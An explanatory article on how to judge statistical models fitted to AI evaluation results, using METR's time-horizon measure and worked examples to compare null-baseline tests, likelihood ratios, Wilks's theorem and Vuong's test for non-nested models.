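# Testing a Fitted Model Against Rival Models, Not Only a Null Baseline, in AI Evaluation Reports

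## Fitted models in AI evaluation and what they can be compared with

Organisations that evaluate AI systems set them tasks and record each pass or failure. To draw conclusions from these results, evaluators usually fit a statistical model, which is a formula with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. They adjust the parameters until the formula matches the results as closely as it can. Statements such as "this system completes two-hour tasks half the time" or "the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months" come from fitted models. How well such statements describe the AI systems themselves depends on whether the formula has the right shape, and several formulas with different implications may fit the same results about equally well.

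AI researchers use "model" both for statistical models and for AI systems themselves, as in "large language model". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of the best-known dataset of this kind, uses "model" only in the statistical sense and calls the systems "AIs". Below, "model" likewise always means a statistical model, and what is being evaluated is called an AI system.

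### Why evaluators fit models

One reason to fit a model is the volume of data. The dataset that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, which makes nearly 6,000 pairings, most with several attempts. A model with two parameters per system reduces all of that to 52 numbers, but it hides any pattern the formula cannot express.

Evaluators also want quantities that no experiment measures directly. The main example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the system succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian define it using the system's success curve, p(t), which is the probability that the system succeeds on a task from some population that takes a human time t. If the curve falls steadily as t grows, the horizon for any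 success rate q is the one length at which p(t) equals q. This definition does not specify the curve's shape. Evaluators have to assume a shape because they have few tasks at any given length, and those few differ widely in difficulty.

The third use is extrapolation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, extends its trend to tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). It forecasts that systems able to complete half of these tasks will arrive around mid-2029. Past the last data point, such a forecast depends entirely on the formula.

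### METR's two-stage procedure

METR publishes its data, and outsiders have refitted them in several ways, so its procedure serves well as a running case.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longer ones include spending eight hours speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR had no usable human time, the length is an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian count such estimates for 29% of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the larger suite that METR adopted later. Each AI system attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.

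In the first stage METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results separately:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are the two parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Other horizons can be calculated from h and β. For example, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

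The second stage fits a straight line to log h against each system's release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Using 12 leading systems from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that h doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the first stage does not use release dates, so the growth is not an artifact of the success curves.

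Each stage requires choosing the shape of the line or curve to fit. The logistic curve comes so close to 1 for very short tasks that a few failures on trivial ones can flatten the whole curve. In a research note of March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR tried a range of other curves, which changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system, by a factor of about 1.5. The straight line in the second stage assumes a constant doubling time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, objects to that assumption.

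METR's published intervals do not cover these choices. METR computes the intervals with a bootstrap, redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data thousands of times and refitting the same two shapes after each draw. The intervals therefore show how much the answer might change with a different sample of tasks, but not with a different formula. METR judges that the sample of tasks matters more, often by a factor of two in each direction.

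METR's calculation also treats task lengths as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) relaxed that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in task lengths as large as the ordinary spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Whether such an error matters depends on the conclusion. Kwa and colleagues work through a forecast that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and uses a doubling time of 218 days. A month-long horizon is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. The date would be 0.6 years later if the true horizon were half the estimate, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice the estimate.

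METR has since revised the measure in its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figures here come from the two earlier suites.

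### Measuring how closely a model fits

A residual is the gap between an observed value and the model's value for it. Suppose three AI systems come out a year apart with horizons of 10, 20 and 80 minutes. Measured in doublings of the first system's horizon, those are 0, 1 and 3. The straight line with the smallest sum of squared residuals rises 1.5 doublings a year and passes through −0.17, 1.33 and 2.83. The residuals are 0.17, −0.33 and 0.17, and their squares add up to 0.17.

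R² compares that sum, 0.17, with the sum left by a model that ignores the dates and gives every system the average value, 1.33. That model's squared residuals add up to 4.67, so R² is 1 − 0.17/4.67, or 0.96. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for their trend, which is more impressive because twelve systems are harder to fit than three. But in the invented case, a line that assumes a constant doubling time has an R² of 0.96 even though the doubling time dropped from twelve months to six.

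Statisticians mostly measure how well a model fits passes and failures by its likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed data, treated as a function of the model's parameters. Suppose a system passes a 15-minute task and a one-hour task but fails a four-hour task. With a slope of 1 and a horizon of one hour, the logistic curve gives success probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.32. A two-hour horizon raises it to 0.395. With the same slope, the likelihood peaks at 0.400 when the horizon is about 148 minutes.

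Multiplying thousands of probabilities produces numbers too small to handle, so software adds their logarithms instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood, and the parameters that maximise it also maximise the product. METR maximises a weighted version, in which each task from a family of n similar tasks has weight 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate.

### Four comparisons

We can judge whether a likelihood of 0.400 is good or bad only by comparing it with something else. Here are four models of the same three results, each at its best-fitting parameters.

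| Model | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate of 2/3 | 0.148 | −1.91 | none |
| Logistic curve, slope fixed at 1 | 0.400 | −0.92 | 148 minutes |
| Cauchy curve, slope fixed at 1 | 0.413 | −0.88 | about 130 minutes |
| Logistic curve, slope free | approaches 1 | approaches 0 | anywhere from 1 to 4 hours |

The constant rate is a null baseline, a trivial model that any serious model should beat. The data are 2.7 times as probable under the logistic curve with slope 1 as under the constant rate. In METR's second stage, the baseline is a flat line, meaning no growth, and R² already compares the fitted model with that line. Beating a null baseline shows that task length, or release date, helps predict the outcome. Most curves that fall with task length would also beat the constant rate.

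A rival model is a serious alternative that could also explain the data but would support a different conclusion. The Cauchy curve, one of the curves METR tried, looks much like the logistic but approaches 0 and 1 far more slowly, so it assigns a higher probability to failures on trivial tasks. On three invented results, the two curves fit almost equally well, with a ratio of 1.03, but give different horizons. Real data distinguish between them better, though an evaluator has to fit the rival to find out how much better.

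Some rivals are nested, meaning that one model is the other with a parameter fixed. Both the constant rate (slope 0) and the logistic curve with slope 1 are special cases of the logistic curve with a free slope. The larger of two nested models can never have a lower maximum likelihood on the data used for fitting, because it can always reproduce the smaller one. In the table, the free slope turns the curve into a step, with certain success at one hour and certain failure at four. This curve fits the data perfectly, but the horizon could be anywhere between one and four hours.

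METR's work contains nested pairs of models. Its original curve sets the chance of passing by a lucky guess at zero, although some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice. Kwa and colleagues say that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which relied on existing benchmarks, adds a guessing parameter to the formula, and the original curve is the special case where that parameter is zero. The logistic and Cauchy curves in the table are non-nested because neither is a special case of the other, so either could fit better.

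Held-out data let evaluators compare models on results that were not used to fit them. In its March 2026 note, METR removed one task family at a time, refitted each model to the rest and scored its predictions for the missing family. It removed whole families because tasks within a family can be so similar that one reveals the answer to another. A logistic model with a single slope for all AI systems made the best predictions, better than those of METR's standard model, which gives each system its own slope. The single-slope model is nested in the standard one, so the standard model must fit at least as well on the data used for fitting.

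All three of these comparisons rank one model against another, and the best-ranked model may still describe the data poorly. The remaining check is whether the model, if true, would produce results like the real ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a case where it would not. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks and always failed another third. Six independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would all agree on only about 3% of tasks. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the shared-slope logistic model, with independent attempts, predicts unanimous results for roughly 60% of system-task pairs, while the real figure is 83%. They add that this need not make the success curve wrong. Repeated attempts can resemble each other more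 than the model allows while the average success rate at each task length is still correct. How much a failed check matters therefore depends on what the model will be used for.

Views on how to judge a fit differ on which of these comparisons a report must contain before its fit counts as evidence for its conclusion. A modest conclusion may need only a few. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's horizon at two seconds and that of OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, and comparison with a flat line is enough to show that horizons rose between 2019 and 2025. It is not enough to support a predicted date for month-long tasks, because two trends that agree on every system so far can differ by years in when they reach 167 hours.

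## The case for comparison with a baseline, and what a good fit leaves out

Comparing a model with a null baseline takes the least work of these comparisons, and it deserves a better defence than it usually gets. An invented evaluation helps show its uses and limits. In it, an AI system attempts 20 short, 20 medium and 20 long tasks, once each. It solves 18 of the short tasks, 11 of the medium ones and 3 of the long ones, for a total of 32 out of 60, or 53.3%.

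### What a null test can establish

Behavioural scientists call this comparison null hypothesis significance testing. The researcher assumes that no relationship exists, here that the system has the same 0.533 chance of success on every task, and calculates how often chance alone would produce results at least as uneven as the real ones. For 18, 11 and 3, a standard chi-squared test gives a probability of about 1 in 80,000. An evaluator can safely say that this system does worse on the longer tasks in the suite.

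Sometimes researchers only need to know whether a model beats a null baseline. Rodgers (2010), in *Statistical and Mathematical Modeling versus NHST?*, wants building and comparing models to replace null testing as the foundation of psychological method, but he still calls null testing a valuable tool for a certain kind of question and opposes banning it. He thinks it suits an immature science and that modelling is better suited to a science that is maturing. He also regards null testing as a special case of model comparison. For example, testing whether two parameters are equal means comparing a model that forces them to be equal with one that leaves them free.

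A null test also spares the evaluator from choosing which rival models to include. Others can dispute that choice, and an evaluator can make a favoured model look better by leaving out strong rivals. A baseline that assumes a constant success rate is the same for everybody. This protection is only partial, because researchers can also pick a baseline that nobody believes in. Rodgers quotes two defenders of null testing, Robinson and Levin, who admit that their own field is full of new methods that beat "ridiculous strawperson control conditions".

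The best argument for the baseline is that comparing rival models can produce a clear winner from pure noise. Take two models of the 60 tasks. Model A predicts success rates of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 on short, medium and long tasks, and model B predicts 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20. Now suppose that the system had solved 11 short, 10 medium and 11 long tasks, again 32 in all. Those results would be nearly 10,000 times as probable under B as under A, but almost 90,000 times as probable under the constant-rate baseline as under B. An evaluator who compared only A and B might announce strong evidence for B. But B would beat A only because its predictions fall less steeply with task length, which makes them less wrong when success does not fall at all.

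The same danger applies to trends over time. If three AI systems' scores differ only by luck, they will still rise in order of release one time in six. With five systems, that happens one time in 120. There is little point in asking whether growth is exponential or faster until an evaluator has enough systems to rule out luck.

A small sample is also a reason to prefer a simple model to a flexible one. A straight line came close to the horizons of the three invented systems in the previous section, which were 10, 20 and 80 minutes in successive years. A quadratic curve on the same logarithmic scale passes through all three points exactly. Five years after the first release, the line gives a horizon of about 27 hours and the curve about 5,500 hours. If the middle horizon were 28 minutes instead of 20, a change well within the uncertainty that METR attributes to its sample of tasks, the line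 would give 30 hours and the curve 35. METR has defended using two parameters for its own trend on similar grounds. A stable forecast can still be wrong, however. If growth is speeding up, the line's forecast will be too low no matter how often the evaluator repeats the measurement.

### Roberts and Pashler's argument

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler criticized a habit in their own field. Experimental psychologists would write a theory as an equation with free parameters, adjust the parameters until the equation matched their data, and count the close match as support for the theory. To judge how much a fit should raise belief in a theory, a reader needs three more pieces of information, none of which the fit provides.

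One thing a good fit leaves out is the flexibility of the theory, meaning how much it could not have fitted. A model of the 60 tasks with a separate free success rate for each group fits best when its rates equal the observed ones, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.15, which gives a log-likelihood of −28.72. No model that assigns one success rate to each group can do better. But three groups of 20 tasks have 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 possible outcomes, and this model would have matched every one of them exactly, so its fit is no reason to believe anything about how length affects success. METR's logistic curve, with its two free parameters, is less flexible. It can match a gentle decline or a steep one, but not a decline that levels off halfway.

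Readers also need to know how variable the data are, because noisy data rule out very little, even when a theory makes definite predictions. With 20 tasks in each group, 95% intervals for the true success rates run from about 70% to 97% on short tasks, 34% to 74% on medium tasks and 5% to 36% on long ones. These data can't rule out a theory that predicts 30% success on long tasks, even though that is twice the observed rate.

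The last consideration is how likely other outcomes were. Before the evaluation, almost anyone would have expected the system to do worse on longer tasks. A theory that predicts only this would have fitted nearly every result that people thought plausible, so the evaluation was very unlikely to contradict it. Model A was more likely to be contradicted because its predictions are narrower. If A were true, the system would solve between 16 and 20 short tasks about 95% of the time, and the corresponding ranges are 6 to 14 for medium tasks and 0 to 4 for long ones. Only 225 of the 9,261 possible outcomes, or 2.4%, fall inside all three ranges, and the real outcome is one of them.

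That percentage depends on which outcomes we count, and someone has to judge which were plausible to begin with. In the 60-task example, most of the 9,261 outcomes have the system doing better on some longer group than on a shorter one, which nobody expected. If we count only the 1,771 outcomes in which success never rises with length, A's share rises from 2.4% to 12.7%, although A has not changed. The percentage can therefore mislead as a general measure of how impressive a fit is. Veksler, Myers and Gluck (2015) proposed a similar measure, based on the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) reject that measure as unreliable in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*.

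Roberts and Pashler propose a different test. The researcher works out which outcomes the theory excludes, asks how firmly the actual results agree with those limits, and then checks whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted the theory, allowing for the noise in the data. (Wolf Vanpaemel's later work on strong tests tries to make that last check precise.) Comparison with a null baseline is not one of these steps and would not replace any of them. For example, the model with three free rates beats the constant rate by more than A or B does.

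A report can answer the complaint about flexibility by publishing the models that failed. *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, a study that simulates how people search for an object on a screen, presents a sequence of models instead of only the final one. Each model adds a mechanism, a parameter adjustment or a change of strategy to the one before, so readers can see which additions the good fit depends on. Each model is in effect a baseline for the next, and a far more demanding one than a constant rate. This method does not rule out a rival built from entirely different parts.

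### The reply by Rodgers and Rowe

Besides their logical argument, Roberts and Pashler made a historical claim. They knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. In 2002 Rodgers and Rowe answered with six examples, three from psychology and three from other sciences, including Kepler's work on the planets.

In their rejoinder, *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler rejected the three psychological examples as flawed. They accepted the other three as good science but denied that these were counterexamples, because it was clear in each case how the theory limited the possible outcomes and that the data might have contradicted it. Kepler's third law illustrates this. It makes the square of a planet's orbital period proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, with a single constant for all planets. Once Earth's orbit has fixed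 that constant, the law predicts that a planet 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth takes 11.9 years to complete an orbit. Observations of Jupiter, which is at that distance, match the prediction but could have contradicted it.

The rejoinder strengthens the logical argument but somewhat weakens the historical one. Under its restated rule, a fit means something only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit, which is hard to dispute. But if every successful theory counts as one that could plausibly have failed, it is hard to say what a counterexample would look like, and the absence of counterexamples is less striking. Roberts repeated the historical claim in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and experimental psychology*, where he called the practice worse than useless because it made people think a theory had passed a meaningful test. Evaluators of AI systems can accept the rule without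 taking a side on the history of psychology.

Hoffmann, in *Considering Criteria for Model Modification and Theory Change in Psychology*, reads Roberts and Pashler as asking for correct predictions that nobody expected, which he considers too strong a requirement for models. His example is SWIFT, a model of eye movements in reading. Readers usually look at a word for longer when they are about to skip the next one. Experiments then found that they look for less time when the skipped word is short or common, which contradicted SWIFT's original predictions. After its developers let the reader's span of attention vary with word length, SWIFT fitted the new findings.

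Hoffmann agrees that the improved fit did not confirm SWIFT, because the developers had changed the model in response to the data. He still values the change because it set SWIFT against a rival theory in which readers attend to one word at a time. In that theory, skipping a word means cancelling a planned eye movement and starting another, which can only add time. Hoffmann takes his reasoning from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a test always involves the data and at least two rival theories. Findings that agree with both theories, however closely, cannot help anyone choose between them.

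### Two models that beat the same baseline

Model A assigned a probability of 0.9 to 35 of the 60 task results (18 short tasks solved and 17 long tasks failed), 0.1 to the other five short and long results, and 0.5 to each of the 20 medium results, whether the task was solved or failed. Its log-likelihood is 35 ln 0.9 + 5 ln 0.1 + 20 ln 0.5, or −29.06. The figures for model B and the constant rate come from the same calculation.

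| Model | Predicted success: short, medium, long | Log-likelihood | Likelihood relative to the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0.533, 0.533, 0.533 | −41.46 | 1 |
| A | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | −29.06 | about 241,000 |
| B | 0.85, 0.60, 0.20 | −29.21 | about 209,000 |

A report on either A or B alone could truthfully state that its model beats the baseline by more than 200,000 to 1. But A beats B by a factor of only 1.15, which is almost no difference. Even if A were exactly right, an evaluation of this size would favour B nearly one time in five. The ratios against the baseline are so large because success falls steeply in both models as tasks get longer.

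Real datasets produce such near-ties too. *Parsimony in Model Selection* (2020) describes how Donnellan, Ackerman and Brecheen fitted ten models to 1,127 people's answers to the Rosenberg scale, a common ten-item measure of self-esteem. The three that fitted best all include a general self-esteem factor, but they differ in how they explain the extra similarity among answers to positively worded items and among answers to negatively worded ones. In two of them, separate factors produce that similarity, while in the third it is correlated error. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* warns that models can fit almost equally well and still make different causal claims.

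For an evaluator, the practical difference between A and B appears on longer tasks. Three success rates do not determine a curve on their own, so suppose that the short, medium and long tasks take a skilled person 20, 63 and 200 minutes. A's rates then lie on a logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 63 minutes. B's rates lie almost exactly on a different curve, e^(−0.00805t) for a task of t minutes, which describes a system with the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. B's rates would also fit a system that can solve a fifth of long tasks however long they are, perhaps because that fifth is routine.

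| Task length | A, logistic | B, constant risk per minute | B, levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 630 minutes | 1.2% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 2,000 minutes | 0.14% | 0.00001% | 20% |

At 200 minutes, A predicts a lower success rate than B. By 630 minutes, it predicts a higher rate than the constant-risk version of B. Out of 1,000 tasks that each take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours of skilled work, the system would solve one or two according to A, 200 according to the levelling curve, and almost certainly none if the risk per minute is constant. If those tasks were attempts to break into computer networks, the choice of curve would determine whether the evaluator had found a serious danger.

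Data on longer tasks could help distinguish some of the rival models. If the system failed all of 20 new tasks of 630 minutes, that result would be 68 times as probable under A as under the levelling curve. It would hardly separate A from the constant-risk curve, since under either we would expect no successes in so small a sample. A larger margin over the null baseline on tasks of 20 to 200 minutes would not help unless the gap between the rivals also grew.

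### Claims that a baseline comparison can support

An evaluator can conclude from the 60 tasks that the system's success is related to task length and falls across this range, and that luck is a very poor explanation of the fall. These conclusions hold under A and both versions of B. They also hold for systems and tasks like those in the sample, provided the evaluator did not try many groupings of the tasks and report only the most striking.

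Numerical claims are safe to the extent that the surviving models agree on them. The 50% horizon is 63 minutes under A and 86 minutes under the constant-risk curve, which may be close enough for many purposes. The task length at which the system succeeds 99% of the time is 5.7 minutes under A and 1.2 minutes under constant risk. So a company cannot determine from the 60 tasks whether to trust the system with a five-minute job that must not go wrong, even with a fit that beats the baseline by 200,000 to 1.

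Rejecting the null also doesn't explain why the relationship exists. Rodgers gives an example from his own research. Earlier studies had found a link between birth order and intelligence, which researchers took to be an effect of birth order itself. Rodgers and his colleagues compared siblings within families and concluded that most or perhaps all of the apparent effect came from differences between families, such as the parents' education and IQ. A larger sample or a smaller p-value against "no link" would not have revealed this. The same could happen with the 60 tasks. If the long tasks also need unfamiliar software, success would fall with length even for a system that could work for days on software it knew. To claim that length itself is the obstacle, an evaluator has to fit a rival model in which familiarity, not length, determines success, and include tasks for which the two models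 predict different results, such as long tasks with familiar software.

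## Likelihood ratios between named rivals

The 60-task results are 1.15 times as probable under model A as under model B. One school of statistics treats this kind of likelihood ratio as the basic measure of evidence. On this view, results support a model only relative to another model, and the ratio measures how strongly.

### Evidence as a comparison

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the principle behind this view, the law of likelihood, in 1965. An observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) separates a weak law, which covers only the direction of support, from a strong law, which adds the claim about strength. In a 1997 book, the statistician Richard Royall based a general approach to evidence on the strong law, and his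 position is now called likelihoodism.

Royall used an example with two urns to give the ratios a scale. Suppose all the balls in one urn are white and half the balls in the other are. If each ball is put back after it is drawn, a white ball is twice as probable from the first urn on every draw, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five give 32. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) reports that Royall called a ratio above 8 fairly strong evidence and one above 32 strong evidence. On this scale, the 60 tasks provide about a fifth as much evidence for A over B as a single white ball does for the first urn over the second.

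The scale also works for the possible values of a parameter. If the logistic curve keeps A's slope and only the 50% horizon varies, the 60 results are most probable at a horizon of about 71 minutes. Every horizon between 50 and 103 minutes makes them at least an eighth as probable as they are at 71. An evaluator who follows Royall would find no fairly strong evidence in the data against any horizon in this range.

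A likelihood ratio can strongly favour the wrong model, but the probability of this is limited. If A is true, the probability of a ratio of at least 20 in favour of B is at most 1/20, because the outcomes that produce such a ratio have a total probability of at most 1 under B and are each at most 1/20 as probable under A. The limit still holds if the evaluator checks the ratio after every task and stops as soon as it looks good. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes Royall's remark that an unscrupulous researcher who tries to collect strong evidence against a true hypothesis will probably be "eternally frustrated". The actual risk is usually well below the limit. If A were true, an evaluation of 60 tasks would favour B by 8 to 1 or more about 2% of the time, against a limit of 12.5%. About two-thirds of such evaluations would favour neither model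 by as much as 8 to 1.

A ratio of 8 may not mean the same thing in every problem. In 1972, Hacking himself came to doubt that it does. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agrees that the raw ratio does not measure strength of evidence across applications, but thinks statisticians could calibrate it to do so.

### Neyman and Pearson's decision rule

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had used the same ratio since the 1930s for a different purpose, to choose between two hypotheses with known error rates. Their rule rejects the first hypothesis when the likelihood ratio in favour of the second passes a threshold, which is set by how often the user is willing to reject the first when it is true. They proved that no other rule with the same rate of false rejections is better at detecting the second hypothesis.

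With 60 tasks and a false-rejection rate of 5%, the rule would reject A once the results were between three and four times as probable under B as under A. If B were true, the rule would fail to reject A a little under half the time. With 600 tasks, a third of them in each length group, A and B are so easy to tell apart that keeping the false-rejection rate at 5% means rejecting A even for some results that are 200 times as probable under A as under B.

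Likelihoodists regard such cases as proof that an error rate does not measure evidence. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) distinguishes how certain to be, how strong the evidence is and what to do, and argues that Neyman and Pearson conflated the last two. Defenders of Neyman and Pearson can reply that nobody should keep the error rate at 5% when 600 tasks would allow a far lower one. A company deciding whether to release a system needs error rates, while a reader who wants to know how strongly 60 results favor A or B needs the likelihood ratio.

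### Why extra parameters raise the likelihood

Unlike A and B, most models in evaluation reports do not assign a definite probability to every result, because evaluators fit the horizon and slope to the data. "Success follows some logistic curve" is a composite hypothesis, a collection of many definite ones, and *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) notes that the law of likelihood does not apply to composite hypotheses. The philosopher Deborah Mayo counts this restriction against the whole account in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014).

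The usual workaround is to compare each model at its best-fitting parameters. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) objects that maximising over unwanted parameters often produces something that is not a likelihood, which is a problem for people who base all their inferences on likelihoods. In practice, maximised likelihoods also favour models with more parameters, because a free parameter can always fit a little of the chance variation in a particular sample.

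In 1938 Samuel Wilks worked out how much improvement to expect from such accidents. If two models are nested, the larger has k extra free parameters, and the smaller is true, then in large samples twice the difference between their maximised log-likelihoods follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is k, so each useless parameter raises the maximised log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average.

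| Extra parameters | Average gain in log-likelihood from noise | Gain that noise exceeds 5% of the time | The same gain as a likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.92 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.15 | about 9,400 |

A maximised likelihood ratio of 20 would be borderline evidence for two extra parameters and no evidence for ten. METR's standard model fits a separate slope to each AI system, so for 26 systems it has 25 more parameters than the version with one shared slope. If the true slopes were all equal, the extra parameters would still raise the log-likelihood by about 12.5 on average, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of more than 250,000.

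Model A is nested in the general logistic curve, with the horizon fixed at 63 minutes and the slope at 1.9. Fitting both parameters to the 60 results moves the horizon to 72 minutes and the slope to 1.7, and raises the log-likelihood from −29.06 to −28.72. Twice the difference is 0.69, and if A were exactly right, noise would produce a gain at least that large 71% of the time. The results therefore give no reason to abandon A's values.

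### When Wilks's result fails

The chi-squared distribution applies only under certain conditions, and the models that evaluators fit often break them.

The usual chi-squared test requires, among other conditions, that the smaller model's fixed value not lie at the edge of the allowed range. METR's curve with a guessing parameter violates this condition, because the simpler curve fixes that parameter at zero, the lowest value it can take. If there is no guessing, the best fit would be a negative guessing rate in about half of all samples. The software has to stop at zero in those samples, so the larger model fits no better than the smaller one. The correct reference distribution is therefore an equal mixture of a spike at zero and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If twice the log-likelihood difference were 3.0, the ordinary table would give a p-value of 0.083, but the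 correct value is 0.042, so an evaluator who used the table could miss real guessing.

The error goes the other way when the analyst uses the data to choose a breakpoint. An analyst who suspects that progress sped up might fit a trend whose slope changes at some date, try every date and keep the best. If the slope never changed, there is no true date to estimate, and the reported gain is the largest of many chance gains. With ten independent chances to pass a 5% test, at least one would succeed 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual false positive rate is lower, but it stays well above 5%. The analyst can correct for this by simulating many datasets from the straight trend, running the same search on each and counting how often it finds a gain as large as the one in the real data.

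Wilks's result also needs a sample large enough to estimate the parameters precisely. An AI system that passes every task below some length and fails every task above it has no finite best-fitting slope, as with the three invented results in the first section. The result further assumes that the models are adequate. *Model Selection of Nested and Non-Nested Item Response Models using Vuong Tests* (2018) explains that the reference distribution for a nested comparison changes if the larger model may also be wrong.

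### Vuong's test for models that are not nested

The usual chi-squared test can't compare a logistic curve with a constant risk per minute, because neither model is a special case of the other. The economist Quang Vuong introduced a test for such pairs in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989). The test doesn't assume that either model is true, and its null hypothesis is that both are equally close to the truth, as measured by the average log-likelihood each would achieve on unlimited new data.

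The calculation resembles a paired t-test. For each observation, the analyst takes the log of its probability under the first model minus the log of its probability under the second. The analyst then divides the sum of these differences by √n times their standard deviation, where n is the number of observations. In large samples the result, z, follows a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true. Vuong showed that this still holds when both models have been fitted to the same data by maximum likelihood. If one model has more parameters, the analyst can first subtract a penalty from its log-likelihood, such as half the penalty in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

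For A and B, every task falls into one of six groups.

| Result | Tasks | Log-likelihood difference per task, A minus B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task solved | 18 | +0.057 | +1.03 |
| Short task failed | 2 | −0.405 | −0.81 |
| Medium task solved | 11 | −0.182 | −2.01 |
| Medium task failed | 9 | +0.223 | +2.01 |
| Long task solved | 3 | −0.693 | −2.08 |
| Long task failed | 17 | +0.118 | +2.00 |

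The differences add up to 0.14, which is the logarithm of 1.15. Their standard deviation across the 60 tasks is 0.219, so z is 0.14/(√60 × 0.219), or about 0.08. If A and B were equally close to the truth, chance would produce a value at least this far from zero 93% of the time, so these tasks do not show which model is closer.

The same calculation somewhat weakens the case for A over the constant success rate. The differences add up to 12.4, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 241,000, but z is only 2.6, with a p-value of about 0.01. A few surprising results strongly affect the comparison. If the system had solved one more long task, the ratio would have been about ten times smaller.

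An evaluator can work out beforehand how many tasks a comparison needs. If A were true, each task would add an average of 0.0227 to the log-likelihood difference, given equal numbers of short, medium and long tasks. Reaching an expected difference of 3.0, or a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, would take about 130 tasks. Results would still vary widely between evaluations of that size, and roughly one in ten would favour B. Vuong's test would need about 300 tasks to reach an expected z of 1.96, the usual 5% threshold. Long tasks are the most informative because the predictions of A and B differ most on them. About 80 tasks would be enough for the expected ratio of 20 if all of them were long.

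Vuong's formula fails when two models make nearly the same predictions for every observation, because the sum and the standard deviation both approach zero and their quotient no longer follows a normal curve. *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014) therefore recommends first testing whether the differences vary by more than noise would explain, and asking which model fits better only if they do. The formula can also fail when two families of curves overlap, meaning that they share some members but neither contains the other. The logistic and Cauchy curves overlap because both become a constant rate of one half when the slope is zero. It can be hard to tell whether two models overlap, and *Non Degenerate Vuong Test* proposes a modified test that does not require the analyst to know.

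### Power laws in 24 datasets

A well-known application of these methods comes from outside AI. Researchers in many fields had claimed that the sizes of things such as cities, wars and earthquakes follow a power law, in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum. With α at 2.5, each doubling of size leaves about a third as many larger cases. The evidence was often a plot on logarithmic scales that looked straight, with a high R². Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that samples of 100 from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution can all look roughly straight on such a plot. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal curve.)

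"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" proposes a procedure for fitting a power law, testing whether it is consistent with the data, and comparing it with rival models. The analyst first estimates the power law's exponent, α, by maximum likelihood. The power law is fitted only to data above a minimum value, which is chosen to make the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve as small as possible.

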